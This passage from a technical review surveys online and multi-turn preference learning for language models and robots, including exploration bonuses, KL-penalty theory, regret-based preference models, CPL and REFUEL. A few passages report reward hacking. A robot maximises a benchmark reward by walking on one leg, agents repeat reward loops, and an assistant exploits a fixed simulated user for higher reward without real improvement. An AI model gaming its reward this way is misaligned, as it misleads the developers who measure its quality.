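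The simulation also replaced people with a reward model, which was based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. This model made the choices according to the Bradley-Terry formula and graded the final policies. It answered instantly and by a constant standard, so the simulation leaves out the labeling problems that had led OpenAI to give up online collection.

There is much clearer evidence about developers' use of sampling than about their collection of new comparisons. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* says that the makers of the most capable models almost always train a reward model and then sample from the policy. Asghari and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2022 assistant as evidence that periodic refreshing helps, but add that doing it more often becomes expensive because each round trains new models. None of these studies documents how often the developers of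 current chat models collect new comparisons.

### Rewarding unfamiliar responses

Online preference training can improve the ranking of responses the model already gives, but *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) points out that it cannot by itself find good responses that the model hardly ever produces.

The information-directed method works within this limit. The policy writes 16 responses to a prompt, which can form 120 pairs. An ensemble of 100 small networks attached to the reward model predicts the winner of each pair, and the software picks the pair on which the predictions vary most. For a prompt asking whether a passage about water in food was positive or negative, the software chose the pair "positive" and "Neutral" over the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The 2017 system chose clips in much the same way, with little evidence of a benefit. This selection only decides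 which existing responses to compare and doesn't make the policy write more unusual ones.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, change the policy itself. They point out that people can often recognize a correct proof or program that they could not have written, so a model that kept proposing new ones for people to judge might go beyond human ability. But ordinary sampling is unlikely to produce a new proof.

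They prove that ordinary sampling can fail even when there are only two possible responses. If the reference model rarely gives the better one, there is a fixed chance that online DPO will stay well short of the best policy for

½ exp(1 / (8β))

rounds, where β is the weight of the KL penalty. This comes to only 6 rounds for β = 0.05, but to about 134,000 for β = 0.01. The proof does not apply to values of β above about 0.087.

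Their method, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss:

α × Σ log π(ỹ)

where the sum runs over responses ỹ that a fixed model, normally the reference model, gave in earlier rounds, and α sets the strength of the term. Training minimizes the loss, so the term moves probability away from the reference model's typical responses and toward others. If these turn out to be worse, the comparisons push the policy back. This is a form of optimism in the face of uncertainty, a standard principle of exploration: treat an untested option as promising, and either it is good or testing it provides useful information.

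To get within ε of the best policy, XPO needs a number of comparisons that grows roughly as

C × log(number of candidate policies) / ε²

C, the coverability, measures how well a single ideal set of samples could represent everything the candidate policies might write. The only general upper limit on C is the number of possible responses. Unlike the number required for online DPO, the number required here does not grow exponentially as β shrinks, but it still grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. The proof assumes that the candidates include the best policy, that choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and that an action always leads to the same next state, as in text.

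In experiments, the effect was smaller than the theory might suggest. After three rounds with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and an AI judge, XPO scored 29.4 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 27.3 for the same procedure without the extra term. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, the scores were 27.2 and 24.9. Xie and colleagues warn that repeating a run with different random numbers can change win rates by 3 to 4 points, which is more than either difference.

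Another approach borrows from video games, where some agents get a bonus for reaching situations they have seldom visited. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, give each response a bonus proportional to

1 / √(N + λ)

where N is how often the response has appeared before and λ is a small constant. Because long responses almost never repeat exactly, their method, COPO, estimates N in a way that also counts similar responses. Each time a response appears in the data, the software gives it a random label of +1 or −1, and a small network learns to predict the labels from the language model's internal representation. For a response that has appeared m times, the best prediction is the average of m random labels, and the square of this average is 1/m on average. A response seen four times gives about 1/4, and the square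 root of that is the bonus, 1/2.

The usual measure of such methods is regret, the total amount by which the policies fall short of the best policy over T rounds. For a version of COPO's objective, the paper proves that regret grows roughly as √T, assuming the reward is a linear function of known features of the response.

After three rounds, COPO scored 26.9 on AlpacaEval 2 with a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model, compared with 22.2 for online DPO. With Llama, the scores were 35.5 and 33.2. Better exploration may not explain this lead, because COPO was already ahead by 5.9 points with Zephyr and 2.8 with Llama after the first round, when it had collected its responses before the exploration bonus had any effect. If the lead came from more informative data, it should have grown in later rounds, but it shrank slightly with both models. The bonus may have helped in another way, such as by changing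 how strongly DPO fitted the pairs. With Zephyr, it also seems to have favored longer responses in the last round.

Zhang (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argues that earlier exploration bonuses rely on averages over the current policy's output, which are hard to estimate from limited data, and that they can lead the policy to give up on promising responses too early. Zhang's method calculates the bonus from past data instead, and it outperformed the other methods in the paper's tests.

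### Why a KL penalty reduces the need to explore

The argument against exploration bonuses starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, π(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y) / β) / Z. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and R. Then exp(r(y) / β) lies between 1 and exp(R / β) for every response. Z is the average of these values, weighted by the reference probabilities, so it lies in the same range. Dividing one by the other gives

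exp(−R / β) ≤ π(y) / ρ(y) ≤ exp(R / β)

A response can therefore be at most exp(R / β) times as likely under the best policy as under the reference model. If R = 1, this limit is about 2.7 when β = 1 and 22,000 when β = 0.1.

This limits how much a policy can lose by never finding a rare response. Suppose one response earns a reward of 1, all others earn 0, and the reference model produces that response once in a million attempts.

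| β | Largest possible increase | How often the best policy gives the good response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7 times in a million |
| 0.1 | 22,000 times | 2.2% of the time |
| 0.05 | 485 million times | 99.8% of the time |

At β = 1, finding the good response would hardly help, because the penalty would keep it rare anyway. At β = 0.05, finding it would bring almost the entire reward, but a policy that starts at the reference model would need about 500,000 comparisons, with two responses each, to generate it once.

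The lower limit is just as important because it keeps the policy from ruling out any response the reference model might give, however wrong the reward estimates are, as long as they stay within the same range. If the reference model gives a response 10% of the time, the policy still gives it at least 3.7% of the time at β = 1, so further comparisons can show that it was underrated. At β = 0.1, its probability could fall to about one in 220,000.

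An Atari agent, by contrast, starts with random moves. With 18 actions per step, it makes any particular sequence of ten moves once in about 3.6 trillion attempts. If a KL penalty with β = 0.1 held it close to random play and the total reward was at most 1, the best policy could make a sequence at most 22,000 times as likely. That is enough to make a chosen sequence of three moves certain, but not one of four. Good play can require always following a sequence that random play almost never produces, such as the route to the first key in Montezuma's Revenge. To play well, the agent therefore needs a much weaker penalty or none, and it then loses the protection that the two limits provide.

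Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, turned the ratio limits into a guarantee. In each round of their algorithm, the current policy writes one response, the reference model writes another, and a judge compares them. The algorithm fits a reward function to all the comparisons so far and adopts the policy that would be best if that function were correct. This is greedy because it uses the estimate as it stands, without a bonus for uncertainty. Its regret grows as

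exp(1 / β) × d × log T

where d measures how complicated the set of candidate reward functions is. Between 100 and 10,000 rounds, log T only doubles, while √T, the usual rate without a KL penalty, grows tenfold.

The logarithm arises because the penalty makes the policy change smoothly with the estimated rewards. Without a penalty, a small error can rank the wrong response first, and the loss is roughly proportional to the error. With the penalty, the loss is at most 1/β times the average squared error. After t comparisons, the typical error is proportional to 1/√t, and its square to 1/t. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T is about log T, while the sum of the unsquared errors grows as √T. The ratio limits ensure that comparisons including the reference model's responses give information about every candidate policy, but they introduce the factor exp(1/β).

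The proof assumes one response per prompt, rewards between 0 and 1, and a finite set of candidate reward functions that includes the true one. A similar result holds for preferences that no single score can represent, such as circular ones. In a simulation with six possible actions and β = 1, greedy sampling had only slightly more regret than methods with exploration bonuses.

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Online Alignment Methods*, uses a different measure, temperature-zero regret. It depends only on whether the response with the highest estimated reward is the best one, as if the finished model always gave its top answer. By this measure, the total regret of greedy sampling stays below a constant over any number of rounds, because the chance of ranking the wrong response first falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. When Kang repeated Wu and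 colleagues' simulation with this measure, the regret per round was close to zero before round 100.

The logarithmic growth of regret in the earlier result must come from the accumulation of small errors in how the learned policy divides probability among the responses. Kang attributes the growth to the randomness that the penalty keeps in the policy, but that can't be quite right, because the best policy under the penalty is equally random and has no regret.

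The constant limit also depends on the strong assumption that, for every prompt, one response is better than all others by at least a fixed margin. The assumption fails if the two best summaries of a text differ only by one unimportant word. Kang roughly suggests counting such summaries as the same response. The constant can also be enormous. For pairs of responses and rewards that span a range of 1, Kang's bound contains a factor of at least exp(4 / β), which is about 55 at β = 1 and more than 10^17 at β = 0.1. Actual regret may be far lower, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

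The positive results for greedy sampling are compatible with Xie and colleagues' negative result. With Bradley-Terry preferences, Wu and colleagues' algorithm is essentially XPO with α set to 0. Its guarantee weakens exponentially as β shrinks, and Xie and colleagues show that ordinary sampling can fail when β is small. The disagreement is therefore about how small β needs to be.

Ziegler and colleagues used values of β as low as 0.03 for their GPT-2 summaries. Even if rewards vary by only 1, exp(1 / β) is then about 300 trillion, so the theorem's guarantee is very weak. Training still worked without exploration bonuses, probably because it stopped far short of the optimum. Deliberate exploration would matter more for a developer who wanted responses that the original model almost never gives.

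## 2021 to 2026: Preferences over longer sequences in robots and conversations

Language models need little deliberate exploration because they start out writing sensible text. A simulated robot usually starts with random movements, so researchers who kept working on control had to find other ways to save human effort. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) addressed two weaknesses of the 2017 method. Clips of a robot moving at random give a person little to judge, and algorithms such as TRPO discard each piece of experience after using it once.

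### Exploring first and relabeling later

Before anyone gives feedback, a PEBBLE agent spends 10,000 steps looking for unfamiliar situations. Its reward in this phase is

r = log(distance from the current state to its k-th nearest neighbor)

where the neighbors are all the states in the agent's memory. A robot that keeps lying in the same position always has close neighbors. A distance of 0.01 gives a reward of −4.6, while a distance of 1 gives 0, so the agent does best by spreading out its experience. The first clips that people see then show a range of movements.

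The second mechanism lets the agent reuse old experience. PEBBLE trains with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that can learn from the same stored step many times, and recomputes all the stored rewards each time the reward model changes. If later comparisons lower the reward for a leg movement from 0.8 to 0.1, for example, the agent uses 0.1 when it learns from that movement again.

In most experiments, a program labeled the clips according to the true reward. In the walking and running tasks, it made up to 140 comparisons every 20,000 steps. With 1,400 comparisons in total, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward in three such tasks. A version of the 2017 method that used PPO fell short of PPO trained on the true reward, though it received up to 2,100 comparisons. In tests on a four-legged robot, relabeling improved the results significantly, and exploring first improved them further.

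Robot-arm tasks needed many more labels. Four of them, including closing a drawer, needed 2,500 to 10,000 labels, and two others needed 25,000 or 50,000. At 750 labels an hour, a person would take 67 hours to provide 50,000.

The researchers also gave feedback themselves, for no more than an hour per behavior. A one-legged robot learned a backflip from 50 comparisons, down from 900 in 2017, although nobody measured whether the two backflips were equally good. A two-legged robot trained on the benchmark's own reward got the maximum score by walking on one leg, but it learned to walk on both when trained with 200 human comparisons instead.

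In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) apply human preferences to physical robots. They argue that it is hard to choose the better of two attempts at setting a table when one is faster and the other is more careful. Their annotators instead watch two complete attempts, name qualities such as speed or carefulness, and pick a winner for each quality. The reward model takes the name of a quality as an input and gives a score for that quality. The policy then learns to imitate recorded behavior given its scores, and at test time the user requests high scores. Across four tasks on a real robot arm and two in simulation, this method did 38 percentage points better than methods based on a single overall preference or on success alone.

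The method can use batched feedback, with people judging the latest policy's attempts before the next round of training. Torne and colleagues avoided PPO because it needs more experience than a real robot can practically collect.

*OHP-RL* (2026) comes closer to online feedback. A person intervenes when a robot arm is about to do something undesirable, and the software treats the intervention as a preference. But many robotics researchers now replace human judges with pretrained models, according to *MAPL* (2026).

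Labels from people can produce results close to those from labels generated by a program. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents trained on stored recordings averaged 75.5 with human labels and 78.6 with synthetic ones over seven datasets. The largest difference was for a walking robot, which scored 90.8 with human labels and 108.1 with synthetic ones.

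### What people compare when they compare clips

Christiano and colleagues' formula assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher sum of rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposed that people instead compare regret, which measures how far the behavior in a clip falls short of the best possible behavior from the same starting point. If nothing in the environment is random,

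regret(clip) = V*(start) − [r(1) + … + r(k) + V*(end)]

where V* is the total future reward under the best policy. The Bradley-Terry formula then uses the negative of the regret as each clip's score.

Suppose a robot in a corridor gets a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal, where it can rest at no cost. With d steps to go, V* is −d. Here are three clips of three steps each:

| Clip | Steps to goal at start and end | Summed reward | Regret |
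|---|---|---|---|
| A: walks toward the goal | 10, 7 | −3 | 0 |
| B: walks away from the goal | 10, 13 | −3 | 6 |
| C: stands still once, steps to the goal and rests | 1, 0 | −2 | 1 |

The 2017 summed-reward model treats A and B as equally good, while the regret model gives A a 99.8% chance of being preferred. When A is compared with C, the summed-reward model gives C a 73% chance, because C started next to the goal and so has the higher summed reward. The regret model instead gives A a 73% chance, because A wasted no steps.

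The human labels for Enduro rewarded merely getting closer to another car, and they fit the regret model better than they fit the game's score. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* also found that regret described a set of human choices better than summed reward did, and that it tended to produce better policies. However, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) note in *Contrastive Preference Learning* that researchers had tested regret-based algorithms only in simple grid worlds.

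The regret model also assumes that the judge knows the best behavior from every situation. *SP3O* assumes only that people can tell where the policy they are watching is likely to end up. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) models people as adding the rewards in a clip to the value they expect from its final situation. If that value is V*, A would score −10 and C −2, so people would nearly always choose C. This model counts C's lucky start in full, whereas the regret model subtracts it.

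According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), summed reward and regret lead to the same choices when both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the episode, and chance does not affect the outcome of any action. Two answers to the same prompt meet these conditions if the conversation ends there. If the user can reply, the choice between summed reward and regret matters.

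### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) worked out what the software learns if people judge by regret but the software assumes they judge by summed reward. Regret is the negative of the summed advantages, where an action's advantage compares it with the best action available. The software looks for per-step numbers whose sums explain people's choices, so the numbers it finds approximate advantages. In the corridor, they would be 0 for a step toward the goal, −1 for standing still and −2 for a step away.

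Using these numbers as rewards does little harm. If they are exact, the best action in every situation earns 0 and every worse action earns less. Maximizing the next reward is then enough to act optimally, whatever the discount factor. In tests on 100 small simulated problems, a standard learning algorithm learned faster from the estimated advantages than from the true reward.

However, errors in the estimates can make the agent behave badly, because the estimates have an arbitrary zero point. If they are too high, a route that returns to its starting point can have a positive total, so the agent gains by repeating it forever, as in the reward-pit example. If they are too low, the agent tries to end the episode as soon as possible.

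In 1,080 simulated runs, Knox and colleagues compared training on the estimates as rewards with taking the action with the highest estimate. The two approaches performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of these the total reward around such loops correctly predicted which would do better. When the clips included steps after the end of an episode, the highest estimate in each situation was closer to 0.

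### A discount factor of 0 between turns and 1 between tokens

Knox and colleagues applied this argument to InstructGPT, ChatGPT and Anthropic's 2022 assistant. People compare single replies, and training raises the score of the current reply without counting the scores of later ones. This amounts to a discount factor of 0 between turns. Ignoring the rest of the conversation is hard to justify if the score is a reward, but if it is an advantage, the reply with the highest score is also the best choice for the whole conversation.

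For example, a user might ask how to fix an error without saying which program caused it. The assistant can guess the program or ask. A labeler who thinks ahead may prefer the clarifying question because it will lead to a better answer. If so, the question's score already includes the benefit of that later answer.

InstructGPT's training used a discount factor of 0 between turns but 1 between tokens, which means no discounting within a reply. Suppose an assistant writes two replies in a conversation, and they score 2 and 5. In training on the first reply, every token gets full credit for the 2 and no credit for the 5. If the factor between turns were also 1, each token of the first reply would get credit for 7. The equivalence between treating tokens and whole responses as actions holds within one reply and doesn't determine how to count the scores of later replies.

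Knox and colleagues offer a new justification for the same software, but their experiments did not involve language models. Their argument also depends on labelers being able to foresee how a conversation will continue.

### Contrastive preference learning

If people's choices reveal advantages, an algorithm can learn a policy from them directly. Hejna and colleagues do this with contrastive preference learning (CPL), which works for clips of many steps. They start from a form of reinforcement learning that adds an entropy bonus with weight α. In that setting, the advantage of an action under the best policy is

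A*(s, a) = α log π*(a | s)

Substituting this into the regret model gives each clip the score

α [log π(a₁ | s₁) + γ log π(a₂ | s₂) + γ² log π(a₃ | s₃) + …]

and training adjusts the policy until the Bradley-Terry formula with these scores predicts people's choices. Take two clips of two steps, with α and γ equal to 1. If the policy gives the actions in the preferred clip probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and those in the other clip 0.5 and 0.1, the products are 0.20 and 0.05. The predicted chance that the first clip wins is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05), or 80%. Training raises this by making the preferred clip's actions more likely and the other clip's less likely.

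DPO needs two responses to the same prompt so that the unknown term Z(x) cancels, whereas CPL can compare clips with different starting points because regret already accounts for how good each situation is. CPL also works when chance affects what happens next. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is a special case of CPL in which both clips consist of one action and start in the same state.

They tested CPL on six simulated robot-arm tasks, using 64-step clips from policies that succeeded about half the time. With one label for every pair of clips, CPL did better on five of the six tasks than a method that learned a reward model and then applied reinforcement learning to the stored data. When both methods learned from images, they performed about equally well with these labels, but CPL trained 1.6 times as fast with less than a quarter of the parameters.

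A program had computed the labels from regret, the model of preference that CPL assumes. A smaller test used 100 or 500 human preferences on each of four walking and hopping datasets. CPL scored higher than the reward-model method on three of them (109.1 to 88.6 on one) but lower on the fourth (48.3 to 71.6). Hejna and colleagues suggest that the labels for the fourth dataset may not follow regret, since one person produced them using a rule planned in advance.

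Like the 2017 work, Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) addresses tasks that take many steps in an environment with its own dynamics, but it learns from a fixed set of recorded behavior, without exploration or online feedback. The researchers saw multi-turn dialogue as a possible use, but in 2023 they knew of no suitable dataset of preferences over several turns.

### When the user replies

User replies bring back outside dynamics, because the policy can't choose the user's words. Developers often avoid this by treating a recorded conversation as a long prompt and training only the last reply. But another model wrote the earlier replies in the recording. After training, the assistant has to continue conversations shaped by its own replies, and these may look quite different from the recorded ones. The Pong agent with a frozen reward model had a similar problem, because training took the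 agent into situations that the reward model's data did not cover.

In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024), Lang, Calandriello and colleagues used comparisons of entire conversations. They argue that a rater who hasn't seen how the user responds can't tell whether asking for more details was better than answering at once. This challenges Knox and colleagues' interpretation, which requires raters to anticipate that response.

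Their test was a simulated lesson. Google's Gemini Ultra model wrote conversations between a teacher and a student who had a preferred way of learning, which the teacher did not know in advance. The researchers trained one small language model to play the teacher, which was the policy, and another to play the student, which was the policy's environment. Gemini also compared pairs of lessons, using a description of good teaching.

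One baseline learned from comparisons of two replies at the same point in a lesson. The judge comparing them had to consider each reply's effect on the whole conversation, much as Knox and colleagues' labelers would. A method with the same kind of reward model and reinforcement learning, but trained on complete lessons, won 55% of comparisons against this baseline with a 770-million-parameter teacher and 82% with a 3-billion-parameter one.

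In another baseline, the judge compared the two replies after the software had continued the lesson to the end from each one. This also did worse than training on complete lessons. Lang and colleagues suggest that such labels go out of date because they reflect how the old policy would have continued.

The team's own algorithm, multi-turn preference optimization (MTPO), trains a model to predict which of two conversations wins, without assuming that each conversation has a score. It then uses this model to compare the current policy's conversations with one another. It aims for a policy that no other policy would beat on average, which can exist even if preferences are circular. The best version won 71% of comparisons against multi-turn training on a reward model when the smaller teacher was used, and 86% when the larger one was used. Gemini supplied the training preferences and graded the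 results, and no person judged any of these lessons, so the results show how well the methods learned Gemini's preferences.

### Two endings for the same conversation

Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, developed a simpler method called REFUEL, which has no separate value network. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty doesn't hold for complete conversations, but it still works for a single turn if Q(s, y), the expected final score after reply y in situation s, replaces the reward:

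π_new(y | s) = π_old(y | s) exp(η Q(s, y)) / Z(s)

Here the previous policy serves as the reference, and η controls the size of the change. For two replies y and y′ in the same situation, Z(s) cancels as it does in DPO:

log [π_new(y | s) / π_old(y | s)] − log [π_new(y′ | s) / π_old(y′ | s)] = η [Q(s, y) − Q(s, y′)]

The Q-values are unknown, but REFUEL can estimate their difference:

1. The policy talks to a simulated user for up to five turns.
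2. The software returns to a randomly chosen turn, has the policy write a second reply and lets the conversation continue to its end.
3. A frozen reward model scores both complete conversations.
4. The update changes the policy so that the left side of the equation comes closer to η times the difference between the two scores.

If the conversations score 3 and 1 and η is 0.1, the target is 0.2, so the first reply should become about 1.22 times as likely relative to the second. The score difference from a single pair depends partly on chance in how the user answered, but these errors average out over many pairs. Returning to an earlier turn is easy with a simulated user, but a real person can't forget the first reply and respond to another.

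In the main experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model talked to a 70-billion-parameter one, which played the user. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model to the original one. The methods in the first five rows use the same type of update.

| Training | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Average over five turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last turn only, recorded conversations and replies | 51.6% | 42.2% | 46.7% |
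| Last turn only, new replies in recorded conversations | 60.0% | 48.4% | 51.5% |
| Any turn, starting from recorded conversations | 58.3% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| Last turn only, the policy's own conversations | 55.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| Any turn, the policy's own conversations (REFUEL) | 55.2% | 58.6% | 56.6% |
| 70-billion-parameter Llama, for comparison | 70.4% | 55.4% | 61.2% |

Training on the policy's own conversations instead of recorded ones raises the average by about 2.5 points, and so does training on any turn instead of only the last. With 500 test conversations, the result for one turn has a standard error of about 2 points, so the individual differences are uncertain, but each gain appears in both possible comparisons. The small REFUEL model did better than the 70-billion-parameter model at turns four and five, but not on average.

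A second experiment took the user's questions from existing datasets, so they stayed the same whatever the assistant wrote. REFUEL still had a higher win rate than the best alternative, with 82.8% against 80.2% on one dataset and 79.6% against 73.4% on the other. Some of the benefit of multi-turn training therefore comes from practice in continuing from the policy's own earlier replies, which doesn't require a user who responds to them.

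### Simulated users as an environment

A simulated user formally supplies outside dynamics, because its words depend on what the assistant wrote but the assistant doesn't control them. These dynamics may not resemble those of a conversation with a person. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this by training copies of the same 3-billion-parameter assistant with different simulated users. For training, AI judges scored each complete conversation instead of comparing conversations. People then compared the finished assistants.

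One simulated user was a language model instructed to act like a person. In a study with 283 participants, the assistant trained with it won 51% of comparisons against the untrained assistant, which is no detectable improvement. Another simulated user was the same language model fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. The assistant trained with this second simulated user won 58% of comparisons against the untrained assistant and 57% against the one trained with the role-playing model.

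On a benchmark built from real conversations, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user model had its largest advantages in creative writing, role-playing and editing. The difference was not significant in math or coding, where the answer depends less on what the user says during the conversation. Making the fine-tuned user model larger improved the assistant further, but making the role-playing user model larger did not.

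Suh and colleagues explain that role-playing models are too predictable, while people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found a similar problem in customer-service tests. AI agents succeeded with 63.6% of human customers and up to 77.8% of simulated ones, which volunteered information and tolerated mistakes. *SimulatorArena* (2025) gives more support to using simulated users as a cheap substitute for people in evaluating assistants. But a simulator that is good enough to rank finished assistants can still work poorly for training, because training gives the policy many chances to adapt to the simulator's quirks.

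Developers also tend to keep the simulated user fixed during training. *MIMESIS* (2026) and *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) both do this, though they reward success at a task instead of using preferences. The policy can exploit errors in a fixed simulated user as well as errors in the scoring. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, the assistant trained with the role-playing user earned higher rewards in conversations with that user, but people did not prefer it to the version from before this training.
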